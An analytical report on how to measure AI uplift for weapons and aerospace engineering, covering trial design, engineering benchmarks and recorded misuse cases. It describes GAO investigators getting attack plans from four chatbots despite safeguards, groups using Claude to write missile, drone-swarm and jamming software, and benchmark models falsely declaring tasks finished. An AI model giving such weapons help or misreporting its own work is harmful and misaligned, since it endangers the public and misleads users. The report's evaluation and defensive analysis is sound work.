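A trial measures the difference between two sets of tools, so the tools given to the group without AI matter as much as the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. It considers their marginal risk, meaning the misuse risk they add to what closed models, web search and other existing technology already make possible.

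Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the added risk from open models has six parts. An analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, establishes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show that the risk has grown.

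Uplift is one part of marginal risk. A model could greatly help someone design an engine but add little danger, because they still could not obtain the alloys or find a place to test it. In a field with few such obstacles, a small uplift could matter more.

Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues have since compared AI with internet access alone. That baseline has become harder to define because search engines now put AI answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use the plain web results.

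These precautions give a clean comparison between AI and no AI. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model may need to compare it with the models people already have. Last year's open-weight models belong in that baseline permanently, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

In tests that use public engineering documents, the documents available to the control group also matter. Seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight tests showed a gain from AI. In the exception, a virology design task, the researchers gave all the human participants the key published paper, and novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers suspect that AI had less to add because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to answer, so the result is only weak evidence for that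 explanation. An aerospace trial could test it by giving some participants in each group a complete folder of documents and leaving the others to find their own. If the gain from AI disappeared among those with the folder, most of it had come from finding documents.

### Four chatbots and no search-only group

A US government test in 2026 had no control group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards activated in all four chatbots, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO published its report on 18 November.

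The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable" based on research, expert advice and visits to the sites. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions some errors, including misplaced roads on a map. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that the investigators did not test every instruction and were judging whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

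Anthropic objected that the GAO could not measure uplift without a baseline, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). As IBTimes UK reports, the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The GAO accepted Anthropic's other criticisms, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between chatbots.

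OpenAI also said the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO referred OpenAI to its description of methods and maintained that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that could be used in an attack.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI put the original requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

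The companies have an obvious interest in playing down the findings, but Anthropic is right about the missing baseline. Its own published tests of military tasks also lack one, as the company acknowledges. Without a baseline, the size of the uplift is unknown, so the objection doesn't show that it was small. The GAO still learned what it had set out to learn, which was whether people could misuse the chatbots. Records of real misuse have a similar gap, because an account log shows what somebody did with AI but not what they would have managed without it.

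The GAO could have given a second team the same scenarios and 12 hours, but only a search engine, and asked experts to grade all the plans without knowing which team had written them. Four attempts per group would still have been too few, because even if all four AI-assisted plans had been rated successes, the difference would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four search-only plans had failed.

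### Choosing the experts

Studies that compare novices with experts often include little detail about the experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, what qualifications and resources they had, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. Each report included several of the recommended details, but the developers reported many of them inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

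An expert in one aerospace discipline may be close to a novice in another, so researchers should decide what counts as an expert for each task before recruiting. The criterion should preferably be recent work on that kind of problem, since a job title isn't enough. Researchers should recruit from more than one employer and exclude anyone who helped write the task. Reporting the range of results is also worthwhile, because a state programme can hire the best engineers and is unlikely to be limited to average performance.

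Working conditions also affect the expert baseline. Zhang et al. let experts use any resource except AI and their colleagues. This keeps the comparison simple, but engineers normally ask each other questions, so an expert working alone probably does worse than the same person would at the office. A small team of experts would be a fairer standard for tasks that companies give to teams.

There is also a case for adding a group between the novices and the experts. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had doctorates but no knowledge of weapons. A similar group today could be trained engineers working outside their speciality, whom a trial with only beginners and specialists would miss.

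### Time, tools and grading

Both groups in an uplift trial need the same preparation, working hours, budget, engineering software and access to other people. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups, so that neither group got extra attention. If only the AI group had been trained, the training could have caused some of the difference between the groups.

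It is harder to decide whether to keep the AI model fixed during a long trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping it fixed, because changing models partway through makes the result difficult to interpret. Hong and colleagues instead gave the AI group two new models as the developers released them. Real users would have switched too, so the trial's result is more realistic, but it doesn't measure the uplift from any one model.

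Graders should not know which participants had access to AI, but this is hard to ensure because the style of an answer can reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were on average 38 words longer and more often contained numbered steps. A grader who notices the style may expect better content. Researchers can reduce the problem by having participants fill in a fixed form. Testing hardware avoids much of it, because a load test gives the same reading no matter who designed the part. Hong and colleagues had two couriers who knew the group assignments collect samples, then mixed the samples before the other staff assessed them.

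A disappointing result may also mean that people used the model badly. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253 and the best model working alone scored 0.492, so the novices would have done better, on average, by copying that model's answers. A trial that aims to find a model's full ability should therefore test the model alone, include some participants who are skilled at using AI, and give the model the search and calculation tools that a determined user would connect to it. Using the model more isn't enough by itself, since the heaviest AI users in Hong and colleagues' trial were not detectably better at growing cells.

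Safeguards also complicate the measurement, because if a model refuses to help, the result reflects the refusal as well as the model's knowledge. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had no safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), which suits a study of what a model could add. A study of what the public product adds should leave such filters on, and both figures would be useful.

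### Harmless tasks that need the same skills

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a missile, so an aerospace trial needs a substitute. Building and flying a glider that has to carry a fixed load a certain distance would involve all five steps. The researchers could scatter the necessary information across old civil reports, leave some contradictions between them and remove a few figures that participants would have to work out. The participants would then build the glider and test it in a limited number of flights.

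Other substitutes could focus on one step. Participants might reconstruct a retired airliner's performance from incomplete sources and be scored against the manufacturer's figures, or they might diagnose a fault that the researchers had planted in a small drone. Simulated flight tests are even cheaper, but they leave out hands-on workshop work.

It is hard to show that a substitute task requires the same skills as the real one. A glider has no engine, and a hobbyist can buy most of its parts, so a good result would be weak evidence about work on turbine blades. Before the trial, researchers could ask specialists to list the skills each task requires and check how much the lists overlap. They could also give the substitute task to engineers of known ability. If experienced designers did no better than beginners, the task would probably be measuring something else, such as patience during assembly.

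Such a trial would be expensive but possible. If two groups of 100 people each attended for 156 hours per person, the maximum for Hong and colleagues' participants, they would put in 31,200 hours, or about 16 person-years. The researchers would also need a pilot study, though Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts and still greatly overestimated how many people would finish.

### When people misjudge their own speed

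It would be much cheaper to ask experts how much time AI saves them. Unfortunately, they can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. Chance decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The researchers measured the change in time as

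S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative result means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the programmers would have guessed 48 minutes when the true figure was about 71.

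The programmers reported even the measured times themselves, but they did so for each task, and screen recordings let the researchers check whether they had followed the rules. Judging the overall effect of AI is harder, because it means comparing the work with how it would have gone without AI.

The slowdown may not apply to aerospace. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they often had knowledge of the code that the model lacked. An engineer who has to learn an unfamiliar method might gain much more. The study also used AI tools from early 2025, and such tools have improved a great deal since then.

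METR, the research organisation behind the trial, ran a follow-up with late-2025 tools (METR, 2026). It estimated that AI cut returning programmers' task time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown. For newly recruited programmers, it estimated a 4 percent saving, with an interval from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown. Both intervals include zero effect, although METR thinks AI probably did speed the programmers up.

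METR also thinks the true saving could be much larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that programmers held back work they expected AI to speed up, presumably because random assignment might have made them do it without AI. Many had also started running several AI agents at once. An engineer who supervises three analyses over the same six hours spends an average of two hours on each, even though each takes six hours to finish.

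A trial with aerospace engineers would probably have both problems. Researchers could reduce the first by agreeing on the full list of tasks before anyone knows which ones will allow AI, and by paying people enough to finish the tedious ones. To deal with the second, they could count how many of the analyses each engineer completes in one week pass an independent check.

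## How AI models score on engineering tasks

Nobody appears to have published an uplift trial in aerospace engineering, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of AI models working alone. Exam questions test whether a model can recall or work out a fact, while design tasks test whether it can combine many facts into something that meets a specification. In a closed-loop test, the model also sees how its work performed and can try again, which is much closer to what engineers normally do.

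Models now do fairly well on exam questions. Their scores on the other two kinds of test vary widely, partly because some testers check results much more strictly than others.

### Exam questions

*SuperGPQA* (2025) is a set of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level disciplines, including aerospace and weapons science. Questions have nearly ten options on average, so guessing would score about 10 percent. Doctorate holders and doctoral students chose the source material, and students from leading Chinese universities turned it into questions. Experts then rechecked suspicious questions with full web access, spending over half an hour on each.

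When the SuperGPQA benchmark launched, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.82 percent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a high of 63.56 percent by late 2025. In June 2026, the 30-model leaderboard on LLM Stats' *SuperGPQA* page listed Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 71.6 percent and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B at 70.4 percent.

These averages are a poor guide to how well models do in aerospace, because accuracy varies widely between fields. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on an equal number of questions from each of 72 fields. The model's accuracy ranged from 21 percent in aquaculture to 77 percent in mathematics. Some single-discipline scores are also imprecise, because they are based on only about 50 questions. With 50 questions, a score of 70 percent has a 95 percent margin of error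 of about 13 percentage points either way.

In the same study, gpt-oss answered each question 80 times. It was right 45 percent of the time on average, but it got only 9.5 percent of the questions right on every attempt and 18 percent wrong on every attempt. Random guessing among ten options would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 80 tries, so the model was favouring wrong answers on that 18 percent, unless the answer key was wrong. A novice who checked one of these answers by asking again would not have found the mistake.

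Technical problems can also affect scores. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reported 72.2 percent accuracy with generic instructions and 54.0 percent in the baseline condition, using a sample of 1,200 questions. Most of the difference came from 335 baseline requests that failed and were counted as wrong.

It is also unclear how much of a score reflects reasoning. *SuperGPQA* reports that several leading models often reproduced wrong answers published on exercise websites, along with the faulty working, which suggests that they had memorised them. Even perfect recall would be weaker evidence of uplift than it seems, because the baseline already includes textbooks.

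*Pre-Flight* (2026) tested 44 models on 300 questions about aviation operations and informally estimates that human experts would score around 95 percent. A compressed version of the open-weight Qwen3.5, running on local hardware, scored 77.3 percent, behind only four leading closed models. The questions are about operating aircraft, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can design them.

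### Parts that only look right

Design problems have many acceptable answers, so testers usually check whether a design works instead of comparing it with an answer key. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), for example, uses simulations to score models on 101 design tasks in nine branches of engineering.

The best comparisons of AI models with people are in computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts in three dimensions. For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) recruited ten designers with 8 to 13 years of experience, who recorded 192 requests to change an existing CAD model, as if asking a colleague. For each request, a second designer and three AI models made the edit without seeing the requester's own version. Expert raters accepted 78 percent of the second designer's edits and 25 percent of those by OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the best of the three models.

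GPT 5.2 produced a valid file 99 percent of the time, so most of its rejected edits were valid files with the wrong change or poor work. Perrett and colleagues also had GPT 5.2 grade the edits, and it accepted 45 percent of the second designer's and 30 percent of its own. The gap between them shrank from 53 points to 15, so relying on an AI grader would have made the models look much closer to professional designers than they were.

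Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*, also found that valid parts often fail to meet engineering requirements. They asked each of eight models to write programs to generate 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those solids met the stated requirements. They also ran a structural analysis, which calculates how much a part bends under load and where stress builds up. Even the best model's parts behaved like the reference part in only 46 percent of the comparisons the researchers could run.

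One of these parts looked right despite such an error. The program had tied together two dimensions that should have been independent, and when the researchers reduced one of them, the stress in the part came out at three times the reference value. An engineer would probably try a few sizes before trusting the program, but a novice might only look at the picture. The models were older, though, and had a single attempt at each part.

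### Whole jobs in engineering software

*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program that the models operated by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 17.5 percent of the tasks. One human expert completed 87 percent, which is a rough reference point because the study did not include a controlled comparison with people. Every model failed all 15 manufacturing tasks and all three structural simulations, while the expert completed 78 percent of these 18 tasks. Three simulations are too few to support much of a conclusion.

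Clumsiness with the mouse explains only part of the low scores. When the models could type commands instead, the best score on a sample of 50 tasks was still only 16 percent. The most common fault then became a file with the wrong internal structure. The models tended to script a shape in a form that an engineer could not easily edit later, which the test counts as a failure. That standard is reasonable for a company that will revise the part for years, but it might not matter to someone who wants to make the part once.

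Newer models do considerably better on a broader test. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks from a collection covering 26 engineering and design programs. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. The main results include no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how these scores compare with a professional's.

The models succeeded in only six of 168 runs on jobs that required several programs. Four of these jobs also had a version that specified the final design but let the model choose its own software and order of work. The models failed all 28 runs of the original version but succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of the freer one. So the models could often do the engineering, and the trouble came from passing files between programs. In one case, a drawing's scale was lost in the transfer. A person could fix some of these transfers by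 hand, so a model and a person together may succeed more often than a model alone.

But the person would also have to notice errors. In 87 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74 percent of Opus 5's, the model stopped because it had declared the job finished. In one case, the model reported that its design met all requirements even though it gave a mounting hole the wrong role. Novices would have to rely mostly on such reports, so they would probably benefit less from these models than the scores suggest.

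### Simulations that finish with the wrong answer

Flow simulation is closer to aerospace, since engineers use it to predict how air moves around a vehicle. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) found that the best model succeeded on 34 percent of standard tutorial cases for OpenFOAM, a free flow-simulation program. Its claim that an engineer who knew the program would easily solve most of them is plausible, but nobody tested engineers on the same cases under the same conditions.

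Later systems complete many more simulations, but a completed simulation can still be wrong. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) reports that one such system, ChatCFD, completed 82.1 percent of 315 cases. Its physical fidelity score, which covers the conditions, the choice of physical model and the features of the flow, was 68.1 percent. If every faithful simulation also ran to completion, about one in six of the completed ones was wrong.

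Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EasyFoam* that existing tests hide this problem because they rely mostly on tutorial cases and on whether the program runs. Their own test separately checks whether the run finished, whether the numerical method was sound, and whether the quantity the user wanted was correct. A novice can easily make the first check, but the other two take training.

### A hobby rocket and one human

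In the tests so far, a model's first design usually matters most. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) examined how well models improve a design after seeing how it performed. Simonds connected the models to a simulator for hobby rockets and set two tasks based on student competitions: reaching a target altitude and landing near a chosen point. The models picked motors and materials from lists of commercial products, set the dimensions, and received the simulated result before trying again. Scores out of 100 combined accuracy with cost, structural soundness and a safe landing.

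Simonds gave the same tasks to one person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions. On the altitude task, this person's first design scored 44, well below the 63 scored by Claude 3.7, the best general model. The person reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude 3.7 reached 74.8 by its ninth and only 75.7 after 30. The difference was larger on the landing task, where the person's best score was 91.6 and the best general model, OpenAI's o1, peaked at 71.8.

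Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the simulator. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training favours the kinds of answer that score well. The trained model's best scores, 80.0 and 95.6, beat the human's on both tasks.

Simonds describes this as outperforming human experts, but the comparison was with one person who had ten attempts. He estimates that the small model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to pass that person, 300 times as many as the person had. The approach is useful when each flight takes a few seconds to simulate, but of little use to someone who has to build each rocket. The simulation also gave the models the wind conditions in advance and left out manufacturing errors, although its developers have predicted peak altitudes to within 2 percent for several real flights.

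The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary optimisation software, which engineers have used for decades to try many combinations of dimensions and keep the best. Such software belongs in the baseline because anyone with the free simulator could connect the two. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much the trained language model added. The general models tested are also old now, and their successors may well learn faster from a failed attempt.

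### Twelve flights to get it right

Anthropic's tests of September 2026 are probably the most relevant to aerospace, although their purpose is military. A model had to write flight software from a written brief for a small simulated drone that had imperfect sensors and flew in wind. It worked alone, with no internet access. After each flight it received the sort of records an engineer would have, such as the flight path and camera images, and could change its program before the next one. Most tasks allowed 12 flights per trial, and one allowed 15.

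In the hardest task, the model's program had to keep a vehicle in view, and the drone had to reach it. The nine settings differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Each model ran five trials per setting with 12 launches per trial, or 540 launches in total. Every launch counted towards the score, so a model did well only if it found a working solution early.

| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
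|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of settings. Opus 5 was fairly reliable in the easiest setting, but no model consistently solved the ones with camouflage, evasion or decoys. If Anthropic had included more easy settings, Opus 5 might have scored 40 percent with the same ability.

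The second task was to drop a payload close to a target. All five models did well when the target stayed still, and even Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 percent of flights. Moving targets separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. When Anthropic combined moving targets with gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and every other model on 7 percent or less.

The third task was to fly a route when satellite positioning might fail. Every model except Sonnet 5 could do this with a clean signal. When the signal disappeared for parts of the flight, Opus 5 finished close to the destination about a third of the time, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. All the models failed almost completely when the signal was subtly false. Across the three tasks, the models handled conditions they could measure and correct for, but failed when the information they received became unreliable.

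Opus 5 changed about 9 percent of its program between flights, compared with 25 percent for Mythos Preview. Smaller changes make it easier to tell what caused an improvement. Opus 5 was also the only model to write a small simulation and test its program there before using up a flight. Good engineers work in much the same way, and the habit would be even more valuable where a real test takes months to prepare.

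### How much 540 launches can show

The number of launches makes the results look more precise than they are. Launches in the same trial used successive versions of one program, so a good early idea could produce many hits and a bad one could waste all 12 flights. Each model had only 45 separate trials, five in each setting. Statisticians often adjust for this with the formula

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

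where n is the number of launches, m is the number in each trial, and ρ measures how similar the results within a trial are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Anthropic's post does not give ρ. If it were 0.5, the 540 launches would be worth about 83 independent ones, and the margin of error around Opus 5's 20 percent would grow from about 3 points to about 9.

On that assumption, luck could easily explain Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview, but not its lead over Kimi K3. The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because all the models faced the same randomised scenarios. Still, the order of the top three is much less certain than their lead over the bottom two.

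The tests have other limits that more launches would not fix. The simulated scenery is simpler than the real world, and the simulated drones don't have faults such as loose connectors or badly fitted propellers. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing on hardware. It also did not give the drone tasks to human engineers, so nobody knows how often a competent one would hit the vehicle. The company acknowledges that the tests don't measure uplift directly.

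### Are the scores a floor?

Anthropic thinks its results are better read as a lower bound than an upper bound. A real user could search the web, start from existing software, test on real equipment and study the flight records with the model. Anthropic also thinks a human partner could have helped fix many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

This is fairly convincing for a trained engineer using a weaker model. Sonnet 5 often failed by implementing a sensible plan badly, which an engineer could spot in the code or the flight record. Existing open-source flight software would also save the user from writing much of the program.

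It is less convincing for novices. On one of Zhang and colleagues' biology tests, novices using AI did worse than the best model did alone. A novice might steer Opus 5 away from a good idea, or stop after the first promising flight.

Performance on real hardware could be lower than these scores. A program that succeeds on 80 percent of simulated flights might succeed on far fewer real ones, because the model wrote it without access to the actual camera or motors. Even a high lower bound on the model's ability would not show how much it adds to what people can already do. If a hobbyist could get the same result by downloading a finished program and adjusting it for a weekend, the model would have saved only a weekend of work. Anthropic withheld complete solutions from the models, which makes sense in a test of what they can write, but it removes the option a real person would probably try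 first.

### The gap between open-weight and leading models

Because developers cannot supervise downloaded copies, it matters how far open-weight models are behind the leaders. The tests give very different estimates.

| Test | Best model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (LLM Stats) | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Engineering software, typed commands (Gao and colleagues) | 48.6 | 48.3 |
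| Engineering software, screen and mouse (Gao and colleagues) | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| CAD tasks, screen and mouse (Dong and colleagues) | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Drone reaching a vehicle (Anthropic) | 20% | 1.6% |

The rows involve different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The open-weight model in the second row is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which almost matched Opus 5 when it could type commands but succeeded on only three of 148 tasks when it used the screen and mouse. It cost $0.80 per task, compared with $18.78 for Opus 5, so somebody who could recognise a good result could afford over 20 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 5.

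The two largest relative gaps are in tests that involve both images and many rounds of correction. Open-weight models may be weakest at these, although no test here measures them separately. Model age doesn't explain the gap in the drone test, because the technical reports for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both came out in July 2026. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually and warns against mistaking it for safety. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how people see open ones, but its figures don't seem to exaggerate the danger, since they put Kimi K3 well behind.

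Tests like these evaluate open-weight models as released, but users can train them further. Simonds's small model scored very low on both rocket tasks at first, but after training it outscored every larger model he tested. The training used a fast simulator that scored each attempt automatically, and the same method would be much harder to apply where only a real test gives a reliable score. For work that a simulator captures well, a model's score at release may be a poor guide to what a skilled user can get out of it a month later.

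## What recorded misuse shows about uplift

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and since 2024 some have published accounts of misuse. Unlike simulated tests, these accounts describe people working on real projects. But they lack a baseline, as the GAO's chatbot test did, so readers can't tell what the same people would have achieved without the model.

The early reports mostly described hackers using models for research and routine tasks. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence had asked OpenAI's models about satellite communications and radar imaging. Textbooks cover both subjects, so the queries are better evidence of interest than of uplift. OpenAI thought its models at the time added little to what hackers could already do with ordinary tools. In January 2025 Google similarly reported that state-backed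 users of its Gemini models were working faster but had not gained new capabilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people getting much more out of a model. It covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. In the other two, they used it to gather intelligence or buy goods.

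### A missile cell in Yemen

The Yemen case is the closest to aerospace engineering. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a range goal above 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound). Anthropic says the group used Claude Code, its programming tool, in place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write flight software, another to do research, and a third to review the first one's code.

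Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had used Claude's help to build simulation tools that run offline and don't need the model, so the ban couldn't take those tools away.

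The failed test is weak evidence of how good Claude's help was. Anthropic doesn't report what caused the failure, and a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to its software. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Claude's diagnosis was correct or whether the offline tools predict real flights accurately.

The group also started with an open-source autopilot, which Claude worked on adapting to the group's own flight computer. That autopilot belongs in the baseline, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how far the group would have got with it without Claude.

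### Briefings and a proposal

Two of the Chinese cases are better examples of synthesis from public sources. In one, a person who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three used Claude to study directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other radiation. Over dozens of sessions, the team drew on more than a dozen public and commercial databases and ranked its sources by credibility. It also drafted document requests to a foreign military office, much as Chuck Hansen did for his nuclear collection. The results included a 23-page report on one country's microwave weapons and briefings with appendices of about 45 pages, intended for senior Chinese leaders.

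The team also tried to identify a component used in a particular weapon and its supplier, which the weapon's makers had tried to hide. Claude helped the team assign probabilities to the candidates, which can make a list look rigorous even if every candidate on it is wrong. A correct answer would count as a new result, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the team found one.

The US Air Force's Space CHOP teams did similar work from open sources long before language models existed, and each took about four months. The Chinese team may have been much faster, since one of the weapons it asked about had become public only days earlier. But an experienced analyst can also write a decent briefing in a few days without AI.

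In the other case, someone apparently connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer used Claude to prepare a proposal for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. The main document ran to more than 200 pages. Claude also compared the system with American programmes using public information, and wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer, then revised the text to answer its objections.

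Anthropic thinks the main benefit was speed, which seems right. For example, someone who writes five finished pages a day needs 40 working days to write 200 pages. If a model drafted them in two days and the same person could check 20 pages a day, the job would take 12 days, saving more than five working weeks. That could matter if the manufacturer was racing a competitor for the contract, but it would matter much less to the navy, because the weapon would still need years of engineering and testing at sea.

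Anthropic also doesn't report whether the comparison with American systems was accurate. Public information about current weapons is incomplete and often comes from the companies selling them, so a model could summarise it faithfully and still mislead the reader. A role-played reviewer might not notice, because it is the same model working from the same sources.

### A drone swarm, a jamming planner and a buyer

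In one of the Russian cases, freelancers set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of small attack drones that could choose and strike targets, including people, without a human decision. They used Claude to write and test most of the software. They ran it in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that a swarm flew. The freelancers claimed to have Russian government funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

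In the third Chinese case, a researcher whom Anthropic links to military research institutions used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radars and suppress its air defences. The software went through 12 versions, and at one point the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software ranked targets and estimated how well jamming would work, but Anthropic's account doesn't include any check of those estimates against real radars.

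This researcher also ran another AI model on an internal network and connected it to the same software. The researcher would have had that model without Claude, so it is part of the baseline, and banning the Claude account didn't end the researcher's access to it.

In the last case, a manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write tender documents for goods that included German magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen equipment for aircrew. The manager's briefings described the effort as a way around European trade controls. Claude and some connected tools gathered prices for about 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets, work that a purchasing clerk would otherwise have done. This routine work is part of obtaining materials, a step that the biology laboratory trial left out.

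The table sorts the cases by the four gains: time saved, labour replaced, expertise supplied and new results. Anthropic doesn't sort them this way, so the last column is this report's interpretation.

| Case | Use of Claude | How far it got | Likely main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen missiles | Flight software, research, code review, diagnosis | One test flight, apparently failed | Labour replaced, perhaps some expertise supplied |
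| Russian drone swarm | Control and targeting software | Simulation and real circuit boards | Labour replaced, perhaps some expertise supplied |
| Chinese jamming planner | Simulation and target ranking | 12 software versions | Labour replaced |
| Chinese anti-torpedo system | Proposal, comparison, some software | Proposal of over 200 pages | Time saved |
| Chinese microwave briefings | Research and reports | Finished briefings | Time saved, and a new result if the identification was right |
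| Russian purchasing | Supplier search and tenders | At least one order described as shipped | Labour replaced |

### Labour or expertise?

None of the six cases clearly shows a novice gaining a new capability. Anthropic says the people in the four development cases already had access to the hardware they were writing software for, and expertise with it. The Russian freelancers had ties to a university and did ordinary civilian programming on the side. These people are more like the trained engineers or state programmes described at the start than like novices.

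JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* implies that the members of the Yemen cell couldn't program, since "vibecoding" means producing software with a language model "without knowing how to write a programming language". Anthropic's report doesn't say they couldn't. People who assign one copy of a model to review another's code probably know something about how software teams work, although they could have learned that from a blog post.

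But "in place of human software engineers" could describe three situations. Suppose the cell's flight software would have taken four engineers six months, or two person-years. If the cell already had four engineers, Claude freed two person-years of their time. If it had none but could have hired some, Claude saved it the wages and months of recruiting. If nobody suitable would have joined, Claude supplied the expertise, and the cell would have had no flight software without it. Anthropic's records could look the same in all three situations.

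The third situation is plausible for an armed group in a country at war, where good engineers have reasons to leave. Building a rocket and steering one also take different knowledge. The evidence still favours replaced labour, but a group that knew its hardware well could have been a beginner in part of the software. The freelancers could also have been beginners in part of their project, since it covered swarm coordination, image recognition and acoustic sensing, and few small teams know all three well.

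Replacing labour can also matter a good deal by itself. A company can usually hire people to do another two person-years of work, but a secret programme can't advertise for staff. Every person it recruits might also talk, so it is easier to hide if it needs fewer people.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. It judges this by speed, scale and depth. It introduces these measures in its chapter on hacking, where it says AI lets attackers work faster and across a broader and deeper set of targets, with fewer resources. Speed corresponds roughly to time saved and scale to labour replaced. Depth is harder to match, but seems closest to expertise supplied.

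These criteria work better for hacking than for missiles. Investigators have studied thousands of break-ins, so they have some idea of how long it used to take to get from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems, which one group did in about three hours. There is no comparable record of how long a small armed group needs to write flight software. The definition also depends on harm, and Anthropic's account of the Yemen rocket and the Russian drones records none. By that definition, the uplift in harm so far might be zero, even if Claude had saved the groups years of work.

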